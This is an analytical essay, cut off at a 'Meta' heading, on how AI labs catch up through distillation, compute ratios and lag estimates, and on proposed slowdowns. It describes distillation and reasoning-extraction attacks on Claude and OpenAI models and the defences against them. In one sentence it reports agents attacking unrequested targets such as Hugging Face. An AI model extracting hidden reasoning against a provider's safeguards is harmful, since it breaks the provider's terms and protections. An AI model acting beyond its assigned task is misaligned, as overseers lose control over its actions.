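Ho's evidence for the saving in broad ability is rougher. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving. That figure also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team used millions of chip-hours on a supercomputer, plus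 cloud credits, to produce synthetic data.

OpenAI's "mini" models provide further evidence. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From all this, Ho tentatively infers that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same range of abilities. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation gains Chinese labs about 6.5 months, which 80,000 Hours likens to having four times as many chips. This agrees with Ho's estimate, but it is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because both rely partly on the R1 results.

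A new entrant may gain even more from distillation than an established follower. Lambert observes that distillation helps most with abilities for which a lab doesn't yet have a complete training process, and a new entrant doesn't have one for any ability. However, a government project is less free to ignore a supplier's terms. It could distil from an open model where the licence allows, but open models are behind the frontier.

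### Why a distilled model can disappoint

A student model mostly learns what its developer asks the teacher model about. If those questions resemble popular benchmarks, the student's benchmark scores rise faster than its general ability. Smaller models also retain fewer facts, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

This makes it hard to tell how close a follower is. Lambert thinks Chinese labs look a little closer to the frontier than they are because they need high scores to win attention. *How far behind are open models?* adds that the large closed labs probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, so the gap in real work is likely to be larger than even private benchmarks show. An entrant should therefore measure its gains from distillation on tasks that neither it nor the teacher's developer has trained on.

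Imitation also can't replace *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to learn from its own attempts because it makes different mistakes from the teacher, and according to Lambert, producing those attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training. A follower therefore still needs its own environments, software and many chips. Researchers have also repeatedly found that training on a particular teacher's outputs made a student worse, and working out which outputs to use takes research.

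### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, several American labs accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which violated Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, and that Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs of distillation and gave much higher numbers.

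| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
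| SenseTime | not named | no total |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. Lambert thought 150,000 were too few to matter for DeepSeek's next model. He estimated that the February exchanges of Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. (Olmo 3's dataset for one such stage held 20 billion.) Some of the exchanges counted in September were not new training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. It also says Alibaba used Claude for research as well as for training data, including to develop training environments and study model designs.

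The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Fable 5, but gave the public no proof. Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, too soon to have trained a model of that quality on it.

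The reply is persuasive against the charge that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs. Moonshot could still have added some of those outputs late in training, since Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. It could also have used older models. Anthropic's September allegations against Moonshot mainly concern Opus, which fits the use of older models better than the White House's claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI later linked people associated with Moonshot to a July campaign that included 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning, but did not say how many succeeded.

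Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, report that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His point is fair about distillation in general, but it doesn't address whether Alibaba had permission. Anthropic's own position on copying is also awkward, because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

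Anthropic identified the companies partly from account and network records that outsiders can't fully check. It says other firms saw some of the same actors on their platforms. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

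### Can the leaders stop it?

OpenAI and Anthropic now show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. To find out how much difference this makes, OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on different material. One version used only what customers normally see (final answers, summaries and the model's use of tools), and the other also used the exact reasoning traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that exact traces generally led to better results on cybersecurity benchmarks. When the students could use a lot of compute on each problem, the advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning.

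OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks designed to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran both tests itself. The tests show how well OpenAI protects hidden reasoning, but a student model can still learn from the visible answers.

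Anthropic also tries to detect distillation as it happens. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how Fable 5's switch to a weaker Opus model extends to suspected distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company has also limited how customers can edit a conversation around the model's reasoning. The limit first applied to new accounts and now applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that early evidence suggests a 90–99% cut in the data distillers collect.

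Even a 99% cut might leave a large campaign with enough data. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, the low end of Lambert's range, they would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 15 billion, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. But the remaining data would probably be less useful per token, because the R1 examples contained full reasoning and Claude's answers now contain only summaries of it.

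Programming ability is particularly hard to protect. Customers have to see the code a model writes, and usually the actions it takes, and they can run the code to check that it works. A follower can train on the output that passes, then continue with its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it thwarted Zhipu's attempts to learn hacking skills from Fable, and Zhipu eventually gave up. But Zhipu then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Every leading lab therefore has to protect all its useful models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about such campaigns.

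Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely and that restricting chip sales would do far more. The surest defence is not to sell a model at all. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But a lab that withholds its best model loses revenue, and Lambert doubts any leading lab will soon stop selling access to developers.

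### Do the savings add up to a factor of ten?

Ho doubts that cleverness can offset a tenfold deficit by any of the three routes. Invention might even favour the leaders, knowledge flows both ways between leaders and followers, and distillation narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. He accepts that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this.

The best argument against him is that a follower can use several shortcuts at once. If distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third, and copying proven methods cuts the remainder to a third, it needs only a ninth of what the leader needed, even though neither saving is close to tenfold. R1 may be an example, since DeepSeek came close to o1 with a tenth of the training compute if Epoch's guess about o1 is right. A distilled model can also become better than the model it learned from. Claude Sonnet was at one point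 better than the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic.

The savings overlap, however, because a student that imitates a teacher's reasoning already gets some of the benefit of the method that produced that reasoning. Two threefold savings therefore probably combine to less than a ninefold saving. R1 also came early in the development of a new kind of model, when large improvements were easier to find, and the comparison leaves out the compute that both labs spent on experiments. Anthropic had full access to Sonnet's teacher and plenty of chips for further training, both of which a follower lacks.

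China's record fits Ho's view if the goal is parity. According to ChinaTalk, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. But the same record supports his critics if the goal is only to keep a steady lag, because the Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute. It is unclear how much they owe to distillation. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial in their later stages of training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. He would therefore expect them to lose less from a successful ban than the Institute for Progress expects.

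### Closing the gap or holding it constant

One test of whether a shortcut can close the gap is whether it would still help a follower that had already drawn level with the leader. The follower's own inventions would still help at that point. Waiting for data to get cheaper would not, nor would copying the leader's methods or distilling its best model, because the leader would no longer have anything better to offer. ChinaTalk compares followers to cyclists who can keep up by riding close behind the leader, which saves energy, but who have to ride into the wind themselves to pass.

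Each shortcut that depends on the leader also has a minimum lag. Suppose the leader releases each model two months after finishing it, and a follower needs one month to collect outputs and three months to train on them. If the follower's model can at best equal the leader's, the follower will be at least six months behind the frontier. A follower that starts 12 months behind and uses distillation to move twice as fast as the frontier gains one month each month. After half a year it is six months behind and stays there. It can reduce the lag by collecting outputs and training faster, but not below the two months the leader waits before release.

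An entrant can measure its lag before it adopts a shortcut and again a year or two later. China's lag has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, which looks more like a roughly constant gap than a closing one. A constant lag can still be a success, because it might have grown without the shortcut. But once the lag has stopped shrinking, the entrant will need more compute or better ideas of its own to reach parity, because more of the same copying won't be enough.

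## Converting a compute deficit into months, and what a slowdown would change

American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months. To judge whether that lag is surprisingly short, we need to know how many months behind a 16-fold deficit should put a lab. A leader that slows down by using less compute gives up part of its lead, and the same conversion lets us estimate that loss in months.

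### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI's average of seven months covers Chinese models since 2023. Many other estimates cover *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best of these are mostly Chinese. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the leading ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted a curve to METR's time horizons and got a gap of 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that this agrees with Epoch's estimate of four months for open models, but also that Mozilla advocates for such models.

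Mozilla calculated that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If those rates continued, open models would catch up within a year. By November 2026, the evidence suggested the opposite. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It says the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip rental and the labs crack down on distillation.

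The choice of test can matter more than any of these differences. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he thinks Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly unintentionally. It also reports that an American government study found a similar gap.

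### Reading a lag off an index

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. The frontier rises by about 15 points a year, so the 7.4-point gap equals about six months of progress. This estimate is rough because Epoch's confidence interval for the DeepSeek model alone runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a range equal to about five months of frontier progress.

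The same six-month gap sounds much smaller as 5% of DeepSeek's score, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Wilkins reports in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* that Stanford University found the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking of AI models. Stanford concluded that China had nearly erased the American lead, but we can't tell how many months 2.7% represents without knowing how fast the leading score was rising.

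Epoch measures a follower's lag from the date the frontier first reached the follower's level, which adds another source of error because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best model scores 140 until August, when a new one scores 150. The next February, one follower reaches 141 and another reaches 149. Both count as six months behind because the frontier passed both scores in August, although the first has barely beaten the older model and the second has almost matched the newer one. A follower's lag also drops on the day it releases a model and then grows by a month each month until its next release, so estimates made on release day understate how far behind it usually is.

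In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Estimating it requires a forecast, like Elon Musk's prediction in June 2026 that China would match that month's frontier by early 2027. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it wouldn't take that long. The two gaps are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the frontier did.

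Release dates also hide the time that labs keep finished models to themselves. If the leader holds a model for three months before release and the follower holds its own for one, then

true lag = measured lag + 3 − 1

and the follower is two months further behind than the public record shows. ChinaTalk adds two months for this reason, since Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. That makes the average Chinese lag about nine months.

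### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose a model's capability depends only on the effective compute behind it, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute is then where the leader was L years ago, with

G^L = R, and therefore L = ln R / ln G

If physical compute grows fivefold a year, better methods triple efficiency each year, and every new method reaches the follower immediately, then G is 15. A 16-fold deficit then means a lag of ln 16 / ln 15 = 2.77/2.71 years, or about 12 months. Better methods shorten the lag because the follower trains with today's methods, while the leader trained its older model with less efficient ones.

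If the follower instead learns each method late by the full length of its lag, it trains with the same methods the leader used at the same level. Only growth in compute then helps it match the leader's older models, so G is 5 and the lag is about 21 months. Between these extremes, each month of delay in learning the methods adds about 0.4 months to the lag, so a follower that learns everything six months late would be nearly 15 months behind.

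The answer also depends on which compute we count. The AI Futures Project puts US compute at five times China's. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis with almost the same ratio, in which the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14%. The ratio of 16 compares only the top labs. 80,000 Hours compares production, and says the United States makes 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

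| Deficit | What it compares | Lag if methods spread at once | Lag if methods arrive one lag late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | compute in each country | 7 months | 12 months |
| 16-fold | compute of the top labs | 12 months | 21 months |
| 50-fold | computing power each country makes | 17 months | 29 months |

The compute ratio between labs matters most for comparing their models. The AI Futures Project expects China to be only three to six months behind despite the fivefold deficit, and points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. If four American labs split their country's chips equally and two Chinese labs did the same, a fivefold national advantage would be only 2.5-fold between labs, or about four months. The 16-fold ratio suggests that chips are more concentrated in the top labs in the United States than in China, though the estimates may not cover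 the same dates or users.

The assumption that capability depends only on effective compute is wrong for a lab that can't use its chips well. The rich beginner in the earlier example had as many chips as the leader, so the formula would give it no lag, yet it needed a year before it could train anything. Established labs also differ in skill. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

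The formula also assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, the lag lengthens by about a month each year. If the follower's compute stops growing, the lag lengthens by seven months each year. Ho guesses that the overall compute ratio has stayed roughly constant so far, which would explain the constant lag, but he thinks American data-centre construction could widen it over the next two or three years. The AI Futures Project expects the gap to stay the same size.

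The number of months also depends on how fast the frontier is growing. If frontier compute only doubled each year while methods still tripled in efficiency, a 16-fold deficit would put a follower about 19 months behind instead of 12. The follower's models would be no worse relative to the leader's, but the lag would be longer because the frontier took more time to advance by the same amount.

### Testing the Institute for Progress estimate

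China's 16-fold compute deficit already takes into account the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Based on how capabilities have historically grown with compute, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that this deficit should put China about 13 months behind the United States. The 6.5 months that IFP credits to distillation are half of that.

A 16-fold compute deficit equals 13 months only if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is close to the rate in the case where methods spread immediately.

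Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves almost exactly the observed lag. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk estimates China's total gain from following the leaders at somewhat more than 6.5 months, because that gain also includes cheaper data and stolen secrets.

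The match is weaker once we correct the observed lag. If counting unreleased models raises the lag to nine months, distillation and every other shortcut explain only four months, equivalent to having a little over twice as many chips. If we instead start from the eight to ten months measured on private tests and add the same two months, they explain only one to three. The two corrections may not be fully additive, and Tveit Ihle's analysis came out before GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so it excludes any gains from the alleged campaigns of that summer.

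The 13-month estimate could also be too low. If Chinese labs learn new methods half a year late, their compute deficit should put them nearly 15 months behind, so the shortcuts would have to make up more time. If China couldn't follow the United States at all, it would also miss American labs' methods, and its lag would be closer to the 21 months in the table than to the 13 to 14 months ChinaTalk expects.

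Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. He grants that a frontier model's outputs are an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The crackdown of autumn 2026 offers a test. The Chinese lag should grow by several months over the following year if IFP is right and the labs' new safeguards work as well as Anthropic says, but should hardly change if Beren is right. However, Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad at around the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, so a lag of nine months could be due to either the crackdown or a shortage of chips.

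### Why estimates of efficiency gains disagree

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is at the low end of the published estimates. Others put it at sixfold, and estimates for *catch-up* progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls, go from 16-fold to 60-fold. With compute still growing fivefold a year, they give very different lags for the same deficit:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag for a 16-fold deficit |
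|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The lab that discovers a new capability has to spend compute on the search and on a model large enough to show it. A year later, another lab can reproduce the capability knowing that it is possible, using a smaller model, and training on the larger model's answers (distillation). Catch-up estimates count all of these advantages as efficiency, so subtracting another 6.5 months for distillation from the eight months in the table counts it twice.

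Catch-up progress is the right rate for predicting a follower's lag, because the follower is reproducing something, but it doesn't predict how fast the leader improves. We can also use an observed lag to estimate the rate of catch-up progress. A 16-fold deficit with a lag of seven months implies catch-up progress of about 23-fold a year, while a lag of nine months implies only eightfold. Two months of uncertainty about unreleased models can therefore change the implied rate by a factor of three.

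Estimates also vary with the choice of benchmark, since distillation saves far more compute in mathematics than in science. They also depend on which part of training they cover. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that *pre-training*, the first stage of training, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. A rate based on pre-training therefore covers a shrinking share of the compute labs use.

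### Cheaper models for everyone, better ones for the richest

Falling training costs appear to help entrants. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware and methods together cut the cost by a factor of 3.8 each year. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which would mean a 3.2-fold fall each year.

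Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a model of a given quality. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including the leaders, can get a better model for the same budget. The leaders therefore discover new capabilities first and keep their advantage while older capabilities spread.

A project with a fixed budget shows both effects. Suppose it can afford a sixteenth of the leader's compute today, and that each year methods become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware. After about two years, it can train a model as good as today's best, which is a success if that is good enough for its purpose. But the leader's effective compute has kept growing 15-fold a year, so a project seeking parity has fallen further behind, from a lag of 12 months to one of 24.

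The main exception is a *performance ceiling*, a level beyond which improvement no longer matters for the task. Software reached over 99% accuracy at reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and a better classifier has been of little use since. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, falling costs let everyone else reach it too. But when all that matters is beating an opponent, as in automated trading, even a small advantage can remain valuable.

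The model assumes that everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, that budgets stay constant, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions favour followers, because leaders keep some methods secret and have increased their budgets. The third works against followers, since it rules out distillation and rented coding agents.

### What slower development would cost the leader

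The conversion also works for a leader that gives up compute voluntarily. At the 13-fold yearly growth that IFP's figures imply, halving a leader's compute costs it ln 2 / ln 13 years, or about three months. Giving up three quarters costs 6.5 months, and nine tenths about 11. (These are months of progress at the old pace. In a slowdown, a calendar month contains less progress.)

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis applies this reasoning to how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than people expect, particularly while China is short of chips. The analysis concludes that limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

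That seems right for a halving. On IFP's figures, a cut of three quarters would erase the whole public lead, even though the American labs would still have four times as many chips. The cut might also cause more delay in the long run, because a lab with less experiment compute finds new methods more slowly. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, halving compute adds a little over a month of delay for every year the limit lasts. Followers would also have fewer new methods to copy.

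Limiting speed is different from a one-time limit on compute. If the leader slows to half its former speed and the follower doesn't slow down, the lead shrinks by half a month each month, so a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, which he distinguishes from halting training. Companies would first give evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common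 limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

He also writes, in a passage Qian quotes, that if democracies alone slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

The size of this cap depends on the forward-looking gap, which nobody has measured. If the leaders stopped completely, a Chinese lab that kept up its present pace would pass them after seven to nine months. If its pace depends on copying, it would slow as it got close. On IFP's figures, it would then need about 13 months to pass them with its own compute, or 21 if methods also stopped improving. These figures assume that its compute keeps growing fivefold a year, which is hard under export controls. If Beren is right that Chinese labs depend little on distillation, the shorter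 times are more realistic.

Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Two years is longer than any of these estimates, and one year is longer than the lead visible today. A delay that long would need an agreement that includes China, unless Chinese labs depend on American ones as much as ChinaTalk believes.

The pauses of 2026 were far shorter. In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Two weeks is a fourteenth of a seven-month lead, much too short to detect on an index that can't place a single model to within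 two months. And a pause at one company slows the frontier only if its rivals don't move ahead in the meantime.

For an entrant outside both countries, a slowdown resembles the frozen frontier in the test for the binding constraint. An entrant that takes 24 months to match today's best model would normally finish 24 months behind the frontier. If the frontier moved at half speed for one of those two years, the entrant would finish behind by only 18 months of progress at the normal pace. But if the entrant's country joined Amodei's agreement among democracies, the limits might apply to the entrant too.

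### Holding finished models back

A government could instead require labs to test new models for longer before releasing them. The labs would keep developing at full speed, but followers would have to wait longer for each new model to learn from. ChinaTalk suggests that if following the United States speeds China up by about six months, and American labs hold their models for six months longer, Chinese labs lose access to roughly six months of new models. The true gap would then stay the same or widen.

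In the earlier example, a follower needed four months to collect a model's answers and train on them. Suppose the follower releases its own model immediately, and that it would be 13 months behind without copying.

| Leader holds each model for | Lag behind the leader's best model | Lag behind the best model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
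| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

A longer delay in releasing American models stops adding to Chinese labs' lag once copying those models is no better than the labs' own work. By then the labs seem to have almost caught up, because the public can compare their models only with year-old American ones. The gap would also seem to shrink when the policy began, because Chinese labs would keep closing in on the last American release during the months without a new one. A government that judged the race by public scores might abandon the policy while it was working.

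ChinaTalk's argument depends on followers learning mainly from released models. They also learn from published research, gossip and hiring, which a release delay would not stop. A delay might also push Chinese labs to develop what they now copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation would at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake competitors. The newsletter also reports, citing a single unnamed source, that DeepSeek might be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never appeared. If so, American labs have influenced which problems Chinese labs work on as well as how they solve them.

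The delay would reduce American labs' revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost business would go to Chinese competitors. It would hurt European and Japanese entrants as well as Chinese ones, because they would all have to wait longer for coding agents and for outputs to learn from while the American labs used their newest models for their own research.

### How large a lead is large enough

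Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that several of Amodei's competitors supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Alberto also writes that slowing down need not endanger the Western lead because China is too far behind. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His former AI adviser David Sacks had estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

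Qian doubts that a larger lead would change many minds. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but when she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". When China trails on benchmarks, people point instead to its engineers, electricity or data.

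She argues that talent, electricity and data wouldn't matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the chips and memory it lacks. Both countries' labs also train largely on the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. These are good replies to the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but they don't remove Amodei's concern that even a follower with fewer chips will pass a leader that stops for long enough.

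Qian's question has an answer if the leader first decides how much progress to give up. Running at half speed for a year means losing six months of progress, so a leader with a true lead of nine months would still be three months ahead, even if China didn't slow down at all. IFP recommends preparing the option to slow down before anyone needs it, and cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the same.

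Waiting for a much larger lead would require far more compute, because each additional month of lead multiplies the amount needed. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. On IFP's figures, completely stopping distillation would lengthen a seven-month lead to 13 or 14 months. To extend that lead to 24 months, the American labs would need more than nine times their present advantage in compute, or about 150 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals.

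## What happened to companies that tried to catch up

Companies that have tried to catch up since 2023 have turned chips into better models at very different rates, although estimates like these assume that the rate is about the same for every lab. xAI and Meta fell behind despite having plenty of chips. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs had skilled researchers but not enough chips. The phone maker Xiaomi started late but rose quickly among open-weight models, while Mistral, a French company that started earlier, stayed behind.

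The Intelligence Index is the most convenient scale for comparing these companies' models. It is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines their results on nine benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis often replaces old tests with harder ones, which lowers the scores, so only scores from the same version of the index are comparable. For example, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 53 in June 2026, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put Grok 4.6 at 61, 23 points above Grok 4.3. The older model's score had therefore dropped to 38, although the model had not changed.

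### xAI

Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023, announced it that July and released Grok 4 in July 2025. Curran says xAI took 26 months to approach the frontier. He gives no dates, but Grok 4 came 28 months after the registration and 24 after the announcement, so his figure is about right. Grok 4 led the index for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

Much of this speed came from heavy spending. xAI had its first Colossus data centre running in Memphis, Tennessee, after 122 days, and kept expanding the site. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that by September 2026 the site held 670,000 AI chips, had a load of 1.29 gigawatts, and had cost $48.7 billion.

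xAI then fell behind. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts described it as an unimportant player that was still losing key staff. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, to Anthropic in May.

SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 cluster to Anthropic, a rival, but this doesn't clearly show that SpaceX had compute to spare, because the cluster's mix of chips may have made it poorly suited to large training runs. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also points to the mix of chip types. In a large training run, the chips exchange results after every step, so the fast ones have to wait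 for the slow ones. Customers' requests don't depend on each other, so a mixed cluster can serve them well, and Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers.

Meanwhile, xAI was training the next Grok on Colossus 2, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. SpaceX was about to go public, and a large paying customer made it more attractive to investors. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that Google rented capacity from xAI too. He suspects that financial engineering, a real shortage of compute elsewhere and xAI's skill at building data centres all played a part. Renting out Colossus 1 is good evidence that it was of little use for training Grok, but weaker evidence that xAI had more compute than it could have used.

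Grok recovered within months. In August, Grok 4.6 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5. On the same version of the index, Grok 4.3 was 25 points below. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the improvement to a longer supplementary training run, better data and an improved training recipe. The company also used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the examples for a later stage of training. More compute and better methods both contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

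Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk predicted in August that xAI's Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" and arrive in three to four weeks. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November he conceded that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. He expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 in another two or three months, but Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

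Musk attributed the state of Grok 4.8 mainly to software and data work. His engineers had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model from scratch, which "took some extra time", and had to clean up a lot of training data, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. Ten times as many chips would hardly have sped up either job. Under the test for the binding constraint, xAI in late 2026 was probably limited by time, specifically the working time of people who know how to train models.

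### Meta

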